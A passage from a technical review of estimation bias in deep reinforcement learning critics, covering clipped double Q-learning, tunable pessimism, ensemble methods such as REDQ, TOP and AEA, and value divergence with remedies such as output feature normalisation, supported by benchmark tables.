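| Re-tuned DDPG with clipping only | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |

On Ant, removing clipping from TD3 cut the return by 80%, and adding clipping alone to DDPG gave most of TD3's improvement over DDPG. The effect on Walker2d was similar but smaller. On Hopper, the benefit of clipping depended on TD3's other two changes, since removing it from TD3 cut the return by 44% but adding it alone to DDPG gave almost no improvement.

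HalfCheetah is the exception, so even in the original experiments the benefit of clipping depended on the task. TD3's return was 260 higher without clipping, a small difference compared with the spread between TD3's own runs, which had a standard deviation of about 860 in the main comparison. Adding clipping alone to DDPG lowered the return by about 1,900. The Double DQN variant got the best result on this task, although it had barely reduced overestimation in the bias plots.

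The critics in these tests had two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units and no normalisation layers. OpenAI's implementation of DDPG had penalised large weights in the critic and normalised the observations, but Fujimoto and colleagues dropped both. Their ablation therefore measures what the minimum adds to an unregularised critic. Researchers tested the minimum with normalised critics only later.

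More recently, *ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that separating choice from valuation is not enough on these tasks. It blends the targets of Q-learning and Double Q-learning. The critics estimate the distribution of returns, and the agent uses its variance as a measure of uncertainty. The blend gives the Q-learning target a weight of 0.75 if an action's variance is well below the average for that state, 0.25 if it is well above, and 0.5 in between. On ten Atari games, the blend was more stable and scored higher than either method alone. On five MuJoCo tasks it also improved on both, but clipping did much better.

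Döring and colleagues had expected this, because overestimation is more severe in MuJoCo. Clipping also always takes the lower of two values, and a weighted average of the two cannot fall below that. Their result is good evidence that the older schemes correct too little in continuous control, but it does not establish that the minimum corrects by the right amount.

Other ablations also show that some algorithms still need a safeguard. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) uses two critics that estimate return distributions, and builds the target from whichever distribution has the lower average. In its experiments, this form of clipping was crucial for stable training. In *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026), performance fell substantially without a different safeguard, which discards the highest values in the target distribution. Each ablation covers a particular algorithm,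 so neither shows that critics in general need such a correction.

### Is underestimation the lesser evil?

Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledged that taking the minimum can make value estimates too low. They considered this far preferable to overestimation, because an actor avoids actions with low estimates and so does not spread their errors through its updates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches a version of this argument, saying that underestimation may slow improvement but overestimation can lead the actor towards actions that only seem valuable.

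Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 9. If the critic rates the second at 12, the actor switches to it, and the targets for earlier states include the inflated value. If the critic rates it at 6, the actor stays with the first action and the error does no harm. The underestimate is harmless here because it falls on the worse action. If the critic instead rates the better action at 8, the actor switches to the worse one and loses a point, as it did when the critic overrated the worse action. This mistake is also harder to correct, because the agent avoids the underrated action and learns nothing new about it, whereas trying an overrated action produces rewards that expose the error.

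The argument also assumes that low estimates stay out of the targets, which is true only for actions the actor rejects. The clipped target takes the minimum for the action the actor has just chosen, so any underestimate there enters the target and bootstrapping carries it back to earlier states. In the example with a fixed policy and a correlation of 0.9, each target is 0.18 too low before discounting. If every backup introduces new errors of the same size, the estimates settle about 18 too low at a discount factor of 0.99. The minimum subtracts most where the critics disagree most, typically where the agent has little experience, so it can change the ranking of actions in a way that an equal shift everywhere would not.

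In *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) named the resulting problem pessimistic underexploration. If the lower estimate has a false peak, the actor concentrates its actions around it, and if the actor's outputs are random, their spread also narrows. The agent then rarely samples the more distant actions that would reveal the mistake. SAC's entropy bonus keeps the spread from collapsing, but in their view it does not provide enough exploration around a false peak.

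The alternative from Ciosek and colleagues keeps the minimum for training but gathers data with a separate policy. That policy favours actions with a high upper estimate, which is the critics' average plus a multiple of their disagreement. On Humanoid, with four updates per step, the method reached a return of 5,033 against 4,586 for SAC, and the 90% confidence intervals did not overlap. The gain on Ant was small, there was none on Walker2d, and the results on HalfCheetah varied too much to interpret. When the exploration policy used the lower estimate instead of the upper one, performance dropped on Humanoid but changed little or not at all elsewhere. Pessimism can therefore impair exploration, at least on a hard task. The agent still learned from the minimum, so the experiment is not evidence against the clipped target itself.

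Besides slowing learning, underestimation can create several non-optimal fixed points when the updates are only approximate, as Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021) showed in *On The Estimation Bias In Double Q-learning*. A fixed point is a set of estimates that further updates leave unchanged, so an agent that reaches one of these can remain stuck with an inferior policy. The harm may also depend on the actor, since *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) links the minimum to underestimation in agents with small actor networks.

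Whether low estimates are safer than high ones also depends on whether the noisy rewards are good or bad on average. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Maxmin Q-learning* with a small environment. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0, and going left leads to eight actions with noisy rewards that average either +0.1 or −0.1. When the average was positive, Q-learning found the best policy fastest because overestimation led it to the noisy actions, while Double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. When the average was negative, every method found the best policy, and Double Q-learning was the fastest.

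Döring and colleagues describe a similar choice in which both sides are noisy, but to different degrees. If the worse side has much noisier rewards, overestimation can make it look better. Underestimating the better side can also lead the agent to reject it. A single environment can contain both situations in different states, and then no fixed preference for high or low estimates suits every state.

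## Pessimism as a matter of degree: minimum, mean and what lies between

The lower of two numbers equals their average minus half the distance between them:

min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2

For estimates of 50 and 44, the average is 47 and half the distance is 3, which gives 44. Ciosek and colleagues pointed out that half the distance is also the standard deviation of the two estimates. Clipped double Q-learning is therefore one setting of a more general target:

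y = r + γ (μ − βσ)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the critics' estimates for the next action. The pessimism coefficient β sets the size of the deduction for disagreement between the critics. A β of 1 gives the minimum target, and a β of 0 gives the mean target. In the example, a β of 0.5 gives 45.5, an average in which the lower estimate has three times the weight of the higher one. A β of 2 gives 41, which is below both estimates, and a negative β gives a value above the mean.

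### The two targets in numbers

Suppose every action has a true value of zero, and the two critics' errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation s. For an action fixed in advance, the mean of the two critics is correct on average. The minimum is lower than the mean by half the distance between the critics, so it is too low by 0.56s on average.

The result changes if the agent picks the action with the highest combined estimate, because it is then more likely to pick actions whose errors are positive. SAC comes close to this case, since its actor is trained on the minimum of the two critics. In the earlier table for ten actions, a single critic chose the action, as in TD3. Averaging two critics reduces the standard deviation of the errors to 0.71s, so the mean target still overestimates, but less than a single critic would. The last column gives the β at which the average error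 would be zero.

| Choice of action | Mean target | Minimum target | β for zero average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 0 | −0.56s | 0 |
| Best of two | +0.40s | −0.10s | 0.8 |
| Best of ten | +1.09s | +0.67s | 4.6 |

With two tied actions, the minimum of the critics' estimates is slightly too low and their mean is clearly too high. With ten tied actions, the minimum is also too high, by more than half as much as the mean. If the actor does not exploit the critics' errors at all, any positive β makes the estimate worse. These are the errors in a single target, before repeated backups add to them.

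The right β therefore depends on how many actions are nearly tied and how thoroughly the actor exploits errors. Both vary across tasks and states and during training, so no fixed β can remove the bias everywhere. Even a zero average error does not guarantee good behaviour, because uneven deductions can still change the ranking of actions.

### Errors that both critics share

If the critics' errors have correlation ρ, the minimum's average deduction for a fixed action shrinks to

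s √((1 − ρ)/π)

The fixed-policy figures in the earlier table of correlations follow this formula. At a correlation of 0.9, the value of the best of ten tied actions is overestimated by 1.50s under the mean target and 1.34s under the minimum, so the minimum removes only about a tenth of the bias. Raising β increases the deduction only where the critics differ. If both critics estimate an action's value at 60 and its true value is 40, the combined estimate is 60 for every β.

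Critics that learn from the same data and targets are likely to share errors. *CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) states that disagreement between two critics cannot represent an error common to both. Its method uses disagreement to estimate how reliable a ranking of candidate actions is, but adds a fixed floor so that the assumed uncertainty never falls to zero.

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Continuous Control with Double Actors and Regularized Critics*, blamed TD3's underestimation on the independence of its critics, and added a training penalty on the squared difference between the two estimates. The penalty reduces σ, so it weakens the pessimism even if β stays at 1. Their full algorithm, DARC, also has a second actor and a softer target. DARC's scores on MuJoCo tasks averaged 3.3 times those of DDPG, compared with 2.5 times for TD3 and 2.9 times for a version with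 the second actor but neither the penalty nor the softer target. The penalty can therefore account for at most about half of DARC's improvement over TD3. Making the critics agree also doesn't make them accurate, since two identical critics overestimate as much as one.

### Setting the degree through the ensemble

Averaged-DQN (Anschel, Baram and Shimkin, 2017) reduces the errors instead of subtracting a penalty for them. *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2021) describes the algorithm as building an ensemble from several past versions of the value network. It averages their estimates, so β stays at 0. With ten independent networks, the errors would shrink by a factor of √10, and the excess for ten tied actions would fall from 1.54s to 0.49s. But successive versions of one network share many errors, so the real reduction is smaller.

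Lan and colleagues' Maxmin Q-learning takes the minimum over N critics for each action, then chooses the action with the highest minimum. For a fixed action and independent errors, the minimum is on average 0.56s below the critics' mean with two critics, 1.16s with five and 1.54s with ten. Adding critics therefore resembles raising β. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same connection, citing an earlier finding that the minimum of an ensemble is roughly its mean minus a fixed multiple of its standard deviation. With ten tied actions, four critics bring the average error close to zero, while eight make the estimate more than 0.5s too low. With two tied actions, two critics already make the estimate slightly too low.

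REDQ, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2021 for use at high replay ratios, separates the size of the ensemble from the degree of pessimism. It typically trains ten critics, and each target uses the lower estimate from two of them drawn at random. The actor is trained to maximise the average of all ten. The lower of two random estimates is on average 0.56s below the critics' mean, however many critics there are. If ten actions were equally good and the actor picked the one with the highest average estimate from ten independent critics, that average would in expectation be 0.49s too high, while the minimum of a random pair would be only 0.08s too low.

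Truncated quantile critics (TQC), which Kuznetsov and colleagues proposed in 2020, allow finer adjustment. Each critic predicts a distribution of returns as a list of quantiles, and the target leaves out a fixed share of the highest ones. But high quantiles can reflect randomness in the returns as well as estimation error. Suppose an action returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, so its value is 5. A perfect critic with ten quantiles would have five at 0 and five at 10, and dropping the highest would lower the estimate to about 4.4. Werge, Wu and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* that the share to drop needs tuning for each task.

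### Adjusting the degree during training

In *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) let the agent choose between two degrees of pessimism at the start of every episode. Their method, TOP, treats this choice as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and observes only the result of the option it picked. The two options are the mean and β = 1.41, which is more pessimistic than the minimum. (They write the second as −1, because they add the disagreement term instead of subtracting it and define σ to be larger by a factor of √2.) After each episode, the bandit adjusts the chosen option's weight by the change in return since the previous episode, divided by the probability of having chosen that option. The same β applies to the critics' targets and the actor's training.

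TOP also replaces ordinary critics with critics that predict a distribution of returns. Moskovitz and colleagues tested the two changes separately, with ten runs of a million steps per task:

| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,566 | 3,390 | 4,412 | 4,242 | 5,386 |
| TD3 with the bandit | 12,477 | 3,458 | 4,832 | 6,096 | 5,445 |
| TD3 with return distributions | 11,170 | 3,392 | 4,560 | 5,642 | 5,003 |
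| TOP (both changes) | 13,144 | 3,688 | 5,111 | 6,336 | 5,899 |

The second row is the best test of varying β. The bandit raised the return by 44% on Ant and 30% on HalfCheetah, but by only 1 to 2% on Humanoid and Hopper. Return distributions alone also helped considerably on Ant and HalfCheetah, so β does not account for all of TOP's advantage there.

Moskovitz and colleagues then kept β fixed throughout training on two tasks. The mean did better on HalfCheetah and the pessimistic setting did better on Hopper. This fits the 2018 ablations, in which TD3 needed clipping on Hopper but not on HalfCheetah. TOP matched the better setting on each task without being given it, but did not clearly beat it. On Ant, the bandit moved towards pessimism for the first half of training and then towards the mean, which suggests that the best β also changes within a run. However, the bandit's feedback is noisy,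 because an unlucky episode makes the next choice of β look good whatever it is.

Cetin and Celiktutan argued that no fixed penalty suits even a single task. They recorded value bias over ten runs each of two variants of SAC, and found that it differed between environments, agents, stages of training and random seeds. Their method, Generalized Pessimism Learning (GPL), subtracts a learned multiple of the average distance between pairs of critics. With two critics, a multiple of 0.5 reproduces the minimum. GPL compares the critic's estimate for each stored action with a new target, which uses the actor's current choice of next action. If the targets are higher on average, the penalty grows, and if they are lower, it shrinks. Early in training, GPL shifts the estimates upwards to encourage exploration. With GPL, SAC reached a return of 5,000 on Humanoid in under 100,000 steps, more than nine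 times faster than without it.

*Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) points out that TOP also requires the critic and the actor to share one β. Werge and colleagues' Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation (AEA) learns a separate coefficient for each. If most targets in a batch lie above the current estimates, AEA moves the critic's coefficient one small step towards pessimism. Otherwise, it moves the coefficient one step the other way. It adjusts the actor's coefficient to bring the estimates the actor follows closer to the targets.

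GPL and AEA both adjust their penalty using the gap between targets and current estimates, not the gap between estimates and true returns. They can therefore counter a bias while it is growing, but may miss one that has stopped growing. In the earlier model of accumulating bias, the bias eventually levels off. Targets and estimates then agree on average, so neither method would change its penalty, even if every value were far too high. Cetin and Celiktutan rule this case out by assuming that the critic is unbiased for stored actions, reasoning that the actor did not select those actions to exploit the critic's current errors. But bootstrapping can carry inflated values into those estimates as well.

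Werge and colleagues prove that AEA converges if its coefficient stays within a narrow range. With two critics and a discount factor of 0.99, this range corresponds to a β of at most about 0.01. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a larger β may still be stable. However, the proof barely covers the degrees of pessimism that agents normally use.

Werge and colleagues trained ten critics for 300,000 environment steps, with 20 updates per step and ten seeds per task. They compared AEA with REDQ and with SAC-N, a version of SAC that takes the minimum over the whole ensemble. The table shows seven of the 14 tasks, the first four from Gym MuJoCo and the rest from the DeepMind Control Suite.

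| Task | AEA | REDQ | Minimum of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,744 | 4,828 | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,661 | 8,678 | 5,425 |
| Humanoid | 5,376 | 5,404 | 5,341 |
| Walker2d | 4,652 | 4,749 | 1,035 |
| Hopper stand | 935 | 109 | 0 |
| Humanoid walk | 484 | 454 | 2 |
| Quadruped run | 856 | 847 | 43 |

AEA scored higher than REDQ on 10 of the 14 tasks, although many of the differences were small. In the standard setting of two critics and one update per step, it performed about as well as existing methods, so learning the coefficients brought little benefit there. The critic's coefficient generally settled at a pessimistic value, while the actor's stayed near neutral or became optimistic.

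### What too much pessimism costs

Using the minimum of ten critics failed almost completely on several tasks where REDQ, with the same number of critics and updates, learned well. The likely cause is excessive pessimism, since REDQ's targets use the lower of only two estimates and its actor is trained on the average. On the Gym Humanoid, however, all three methods scored about the same, so even very strong pessimism does not always prevent learning.

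Pessimism can also weaken exploration, which Ciosek and colleagues tried to prevent by gathering data with a separate, optimistic policy. They kept the minimum in the critics' targets but tuned the β in the actor's training objective. They selected 3.65 with one update per environment step and 2.54 with four, both well above 1, the value equivalent to taking the minimum. Their search excluded values below 1, and they tested each setting with a single seed and scored it on the first 250,000 steps, so the exact values mean little. Still, a strongly pessimistic actor performed well when another policy explored, which complicates the case against pessimism. In AEA the actor gathers its own data, which may be why AEA's coefficient moved in the opposite direction.

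The clearest recent evidence on data collection comes from agents with small actors. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro trained SAC on DeepMind Control tasks with critics of the usual size. They cut the actor's two hidden layers from 256 units each to 128, 32 or 8, which left 32%, 5% or 1% of its weights. Small actors are useful because a robot needs only the actor after training.

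As the actor shrank, its returns fell, along with the critics' estimates and the randomness of the actor's choices. The critics also overfitted more, as their errors on data from a separate run grew relative to those on their own training data. To test whether the small networks were simply incapable of good behaviour, the researchers swapped data between small and full-sized actors. A full-sized actor that learned from a smaller actor's experience did worse the smaller that actor was. The smallest actor generally improved when it learned from a full-sized actor's experience, at least on the tasks where shrinking had hurt most. Poor data therefore explained much of the fall in returns.

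They then replaced the minimum with the mean or the maximum, both in the critics' targets and in the actor's objective. Of everything they tried, this helped small actors most. When the task was to make a one-legged robot hop, some small actors trained this way outperformed the full-sized actor trained with the minimum. The mean also helped a full-sized actor when the researchers hid two thirds of the observations from it. Agents that learn from camera images benefited too, but less.

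The researchers attribute the poor data to underestimation, but the fall in estimates does not establish this. They compared the small-actor agents' estimates with those of the full-sized agent, not with the returns each policy earned. A worse policy has lower true Q-values, so an accurate critic would also give lower estimates. The gains from the mean and the maximum are better evidence that the minimum was too pessimistic, but they do not separate the benefit of more accurate values from that of bolder exploration.

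The same study tested layer normalisation, spectral normalisation, weight decay, a penalty on distance from the initial weights, and regular resets of the critics' output layer. Many of these raised the value estimates but did little to improve returns, except on the humanoid walking task, where some of them reduced the loss. The agents still used the minimum in all these tests, and the two normalisation methods applied to only one hidden layer of each critic. The results therefore do not show how well a fully normalised critic would do with the mean.

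### A 2026 argument for more pessimism

Some methods have moved towards the mean, but Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement*, add a penalty on top of the minimum. Each critic predicts the mean and standard deviation of the return. For every target, the method takes the absolute value of a random draw from a zero-mean Gaussian, multiplies it by the predicted standard deviation and subtracts the result from the predicted mean. It then takes the lower of the two critics' reduced values. The actor's objective includes the same kind of penalty.

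Gao and colleagues argue that TD3 and SAC still overestimate because noisy targets create errors and the actor's updates amplify them. They draw the penalty at random, hoping to limit this feedback without permanently suppressing exploration. Unlike the penalty from a larger β, theirs does not vanish when the critics agree, so it can offset an error that both share. But like truncated quantiles, it also marks down actions whose returns vary by chance, even if the critics estimate their values exactly, because the predicted standard deviation includes real randomness in the returns.

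Gao and colleagues acknowledge that too much pessimism can reverse the ranking of two actions, but it does not do so in their example. A familiar action is worth 1 and an unfamiliar one 2. The critic overestimates these values by 0.01 and 0.1, and the penalties subtract 0.01 and 0.5, leaving 1.0 and 1.6. The ranking would flip only if the unfamiliar action's penalty exceeded 1.1. Gao and colleagues report competitive or better results on eight control tasks, but their method also gives less weight to uncertain training samples, so the overall scores do not isolate the effect of the extra pessimism.

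## Value divergence: inflated estimates caused by network training

When a network raises its value estimate for one state, it also changes its estimates for other states, including those used to compute its own targets. This can cause value divergence, in which estimates grow uncontrollably, even for states and actions in the agent's own data. This growth can occur without a choice among noisy estimates. If training raises both critics' estimates together, a pessimistic target rises too.

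### Growth without a maximum

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt et al., 2018) illustrates value divergence with a classic example that has two states and a single weight w. The agent estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w. The first state leads to the second and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. If the agent updates only the first state, with a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, which is above the current estimate when w is positive. Each update therefore raises w, which raises the target by almost twice as much. At a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, so an initial weight of 1 grows to 107 after 50 updates and to about 11,500 after 100.

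The example has no actor, maximum or noise, but it does depend on skewed data. An agent that followed the environment's own dynamics would update the second state several times for each update of the first, and w would return to zero.

Clipped double Q-learning would not stop the growth. If two such critics start with different positive weights, both weights move towards the same target, so the lower weight stays lower. The target is 1.98 times the lower weight, so that weight still grows by 9.8% per update, and the higher weight eventually grows with it.

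More generally, suppose that raising the current estimate by one point also raises the next-state estimate by k points. An update with learning rate α then multiplies the gap between estimate and target by

1 + α(γk − 1)

The gap shrinks if γk is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the gap grows once k exceeds about 1.01. The table shows the effect at a learning rate of 0.1.

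| k | Example | Change in the gap per update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Separate table entries | −10% |
| 1 | Two states the network cannot tell apart | −0.1% |
| 2 | The two-state example | +9.8% |
| 4.5 | A distant input to a neural network | +35% |

The last row comes from Yue, Lu and colleagues (*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, 2023). They found that changing an ordinary two-layer network's prediction at one point changed its prediction at a distant point about 4.5 times as much. They called the resulting loop self-excitation and derived a condition for it that covers a whole dataset. The condition replaces γk − 1 with a matrix describing how an update to each stored transition affects every other estimate and target. Training diverges if the matrix has an eigenvalue with a positive real part.

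Their theory assumes a fixed dataset, no target network and an actor whose choices have settled. It predicts well under those assumptions. In one run with plain gradient descent, they fitted a line to the inverse of the estimates between steps 450 and 500. The line reached zero at step 605, where training collapsed.

### The loop in an actor-critic agent

In robot control, the loop runs as follows:

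1. For a stored next state, the actor proposes an action that the agent has never tried there.
2. The critic has to extrapolate. Far from its data, a standard network becomes nearly linear, so its estimate can keep rising in one direction, and the actor follows it towards the limits of the allowed range.
3. The bootstrapped target carries the high estimate back to the stored state and action.
4. The large error produces a large gradient. The update raises the estimate for the stored action and, through shared weights, the estimate for the untried one.
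5. The optimiser amplifies the change, the target rises again and the cycle repeats.

New experience can break the loop once the agent tries the overrated action, but a high replay ratio allows more cycles before that happens.

The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second, which normally keeps its steps close to the learning rate. With common settings, the average of squares covers about 1,000 updates, so it reacts slowly. If gradients suddenly become much larger and stay that way, Adam's steps briefly reach about 6.6 times the learning rate.

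### The priming experiment

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024), Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues looked for this loop in agents that stop learning at high replay ratios. Nikishin and colleagues (2022) had attributed such failures to a primacy bias, in which agents overfit their first experiences. Their evidence included a priming experiment, which Hussing and colleagues repeated on finger-spin, a DeepMind Control task in which a simulated finger spins a hinged object.

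A SAC agent with two critics, which used the lower of their two estimates in its targets, collected 1,000 random samples. It then trained on them for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates before normal training resumed. Each update used 256 samples, so the longest version used each sample about 25,600 times.

The critic's average estimate for the stored actions started at a reasonable level and then exploded. The published plots use a scale up to 10 million, although true values on this task cannot exceed 100. Adam's average of squared gradients grew along with the estimates. Longer priming led to larger estimates and delayed learning, but contrary to the 2022 result, the agents could still learn given enough new data. In some runs, the agent first had to unlearn the high values. In others, the estimates fell from very high to very low and the critic's internal features collapsed into a few dimensions,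 after which some agents recovered and others did not.

Hussing and colleagues argue that overfitting cannot explain these results. An overfitted critic would be accurate on its training data, but these estimates were wrong even there. Priming is an artificial worst case, but they found the same pattern in ordinary training on the humanoid running task at a replay ratio of 32. Values diverged at different times in different runs, sometimes late in training, and the critic's training error rose with them.

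They then tested which changes would limit the growth during priming:

- **Keeping the actor near the data.** A penalty on the distance between the actor's action and the stored one made the divergence much smaller but did not eliminate it. This supports the idea that untried actions trigger the loop. Keeping the penalty throughout training would impair exploration.
- **Weight decay.** Shrinking the weights reduced the divergence, but returns stayed well below the best level.
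- **Dropout.** Randomly switching off units also reduced the divergence, and the agent recovered a good part of its return. With a different activation function, however, dropout made performance much worse.
- **Changing the optimiser.** Gradient descent with momentum almost eliminated the divergence. RMSProp, which keeps Adam's average of squares but not its momentum, made it worse.

Weight decay and dropout need tuning for each task, which takes a lot of compute at high replay ratios. In Yue and colleagues' test on a fixed dataset, layer normalisation prevented divergence, but weight decay and dropout did not.

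Hussing and colleagues conclude from the optimiser test that the average of squared gradients, rather than momentum, probably causes the divergence. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since averaging the squares as in Adam, but without momentum, produces a first step of about 32 times the learning rate when gradients suddenly jump. But gradient descent may have trained the critic too slowly for the loop to develop, and Hussing and colleagues note that values can converge very slowly without a modern optimiser. In Yue and colleagues' theory, gradient descent and Adam have the same condition for divergence and differ only in how fast the values grow.

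### Scaling the features to unit length

Hussing and colleagues' own remedy changes one line of the critic. The layers before the last turn each state and action into a list of numbers, the features φ, and the last layer multiplies these by its weights w and adds up the results. Output feature normalisation (OFN) first divides the features by their length:

Q(s, a) = w · φ / ‖φ‖

OFN divides the features by their length, so (3, 4) and (300, 400) both become (0.6, 0.8), and an unfamiliar action can no longer get a high value just by producing large features. The estimate can never exceed the length of w, the last layer's weight vector. This limit can still rise as w grows, but only the last layer sets the scale of the values. Doubling every weight in an ordinary three-layer network without bias terms multiplies the output by eight, whereas with OFN it only doubles the output.

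OFN also weakens the feedback. When an update changes only w, the effect on another estimate is proportional to the dot product of the two feature lists. If both lists have Euclidean length 1, that product is at most 1, so k cannot exceed 1 and the gap between estimate and target cannot grow. Earlier layers can still create feedback, so this argument does not guarantee that the whole network is stable.

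After 100,000 priming updates, an agent with OFN started learning immediately and reached nearly the same return as an unprimed SAC agent. Its value estimates stayed at roughly a tenth of the undiscounted return, as expected with a discount factor of 0.99.

Hussing and colleagues next ran normal training on 15 DeepMind Control tasks, with 500,000 environment steps and ten seeds per task. They compared OFN with ordinary SAC and with SAC plus resets, which periodically reinitialise all networks and retrain them from the replay buffer.

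| Replay ratio | Result with OFN |
|---|---|
| 8 | Clearly better than SAC without resets, and similar on average to SAC with resets at a ratio of 32 |
| 32 | Clearly better than SAC without resets, but slightly worse than OFN at 8 |
| 32, resetting the actor | Recovers much of the loss from 8 to 32 |
| 32, resetting all networks | Best average of all the agents tested |

Resetting the actor helped, which suggests that some of the remaining problems were outside the critic. Resetting the critic as well helped further, so OFN had not solved every problem in the critic either.

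On the dog tasks, SAC with resets at a replay ratio of 32 did no better than a random policy. OFN learned all four tasks at a ratio of 1, without resets. With resets and a ratio of 8, it matched TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the environment and plans with it, although the TD-MPC2 results came from only three seeds. These agents were still far from mastering the hardest task, dog running, where the return axis in Hussing and colleagues' plots extends only slightly past 150 out of a possible 1,000. Since OFN helped even at a ratio of 1, divergence may not require unusually heavy data reuse. The comparison does not prove that divergence was the main obstacle, because normalisation can also improve learning in other ways, such as by keeping gradients moderate.

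### Dropping the second critic

All the OFN agents above still used the minimum of two critics. If OFN prevents runaway values, this minimum may be unnecessary. Hussing and colleagues tested this most directly on hopper-hop, a task in which a one-legged robot must hop forward. At a replay ratio of 32, OFN with two critics had done worse on this task than SAC with resets. The researchers suspected that the task was sensitive to pessimism and that resets helped by temporarily removing it.

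With a single critic, the OFN agent no longer got stuck with a poor policy, and it outperformed SAC with full resets. So once the critic was normalised, taking the minimum over critics hurt performance on this task. But only a few tasks benefited from using a single critic, and on some others it made learning unstable. Hussing and colleagues infer that maximisation bias and divergence are "likely orthogonal phenomena" and that both need to be addressed. On this view, OFN is needed to address divergence and the minimum to address bias.

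The instability is weak evidence for the second half of that claim, because removing a critic removes both the pessimism and a second estimate whose errors partly cancel those of the first. In the earlier example with ten tied actions and independent errors of standard deviation s, replacing the minimum with a single critic raises the average error by 0.87s, while replacing it with the mean of two critics raises it by only 0.42s. About half of the increase with a single critic therefore comes from losing the second estimate. An agent that is unstable with one critic might be stable with the mean of two.

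OFN may also have failed to fully prevent divergence on the unstable tasks, since the last layer's weights can still grow. Value estimates from those tasks could help distinguish this from maximisation bias. The success on hopper-hop is also ambiguous, because SAC's actor is also trained on the minimum of the two critics, so using a single critic changes how the agent explores as well as what the critic learns.

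The two-state example shows that the two causes are distinct, but they can interact. In the earlier model of accumulating bias, the errors stay the same size and the bias levels off. If errors instead grow in proportion to the values, so that the maximum adds a fixed share of the current estimate, each backup multiplies the estimate by 0.99 × (1 + share). Once that share exceeds about 1%, maximisation bias makes the estimate grow without bound. A remedy for either cause can then reduce the other.

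### Attempts to separate the causes

Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues had already varied the two causes separately on 57 Atari games, using 336 combinations of settings per game. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, so no true value could exceed 100, and counted the runs in which an estimate did. Ordinary Q-learning exceeded the limit in 61% of runs. The share fell to 33% when an older copy of the network chose the next action and the current network valued it. This reduces maximisation bias, but the target still changes with every update. Double Q-learning, in which the older copy supplies the value, exceeded the limit in about 10% of runs.

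Using the older copy both to choose and to value the action was also among the most stable options, even though it doesn't separate the two roles. Delaying the feedback therefore seems to have mattered more than correcting the bias, but both helped. Even without a remedy, estimates often grew only temporarily, and could pass a million before falling back below 100.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder loop in agents with a few discrete actions. A positive reward raises an action's value in one state and also in the similar next state, because the network generalises. The maximum then tends to select the same action again, which raises its value further. If the two estimates rise equally, they settle at r / (1 − γ), or 100 for a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99.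 This corresponds to k = 1 in the table, where the gap closes very slowly but does not grow. On the Atari game Alien, the highest-valued next action matched the previous action unusually often. This may be a sign of the loop, but repeating an action for several frames is often the right choice anyway.

In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) measured the extrapolation step directly for continuous control. They trained a TD3 agent with a regularised critic and the minimum target to make the simulated dog walk, and held out 5% of its transitions for testing. They also returned the simulator to the held-out states and recorded what happened when the current actor chose the action. The critic's error was larger on the held-out transitions than on its training data, and larger still on the actor's own choices. Overestimation increased as they raised the replay ratio from 1 to 8 to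 16. The values no longer diverged irrecoverably, but severe early overestimation took a long time to fade.

They then replaced 5% of each training batch with transitions from a learned model, which predicted the result of the actor's current action. The early overestimation disappeared, and the error on the actor's choices fell to the level of the set-aside data. On the dog tasks, returns held steady or improved as the replay ratio rose, whereas without the generated data they had stagnated or fallen. When the model used random actions instead, performance dropped almost to the level without generated data, so the benefit came from training on the actions the actor prefers. This shows that regularisation and the minimum together can leave a large error, but it does not fully separate the two causes. The critic has to extrapolate to the actor's preferred actions, and those actions are also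 the most likely to be overestimated, so training on them corrects both problems.

In the largest recent test, the minimum offered little protection against divergence. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, ran 612 training runs of SAC and TD3 with the minimum target and automatically stopped any run whose critic error or values exploded. Their networks had 2,048 units per layer, eight times the usual width, and most runs used no normalisation. At a replay ratio of 4, they had to stop 31 of 64 SAC runs on Walker2d within 80,000 environment steps. Values were still rising in most of the other 33, whose median final value was about 104,000.

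Divergence depended strongly on network size and batch size. At a replay ratio of 16, value estimates on Walker2d diverged within 30,000 steps in all ten runs with wide networks and larger batches, while none of 24 runs with standard networks and smaller batches diverged within 40,000. Divergence also depended on the task. On HalfCheetah, no run diverged and the agents kept learning for at least 60,000 steps, even though more than three quarters of the critic's units became inactive, which is another common explanation for failure at high replay ratios.

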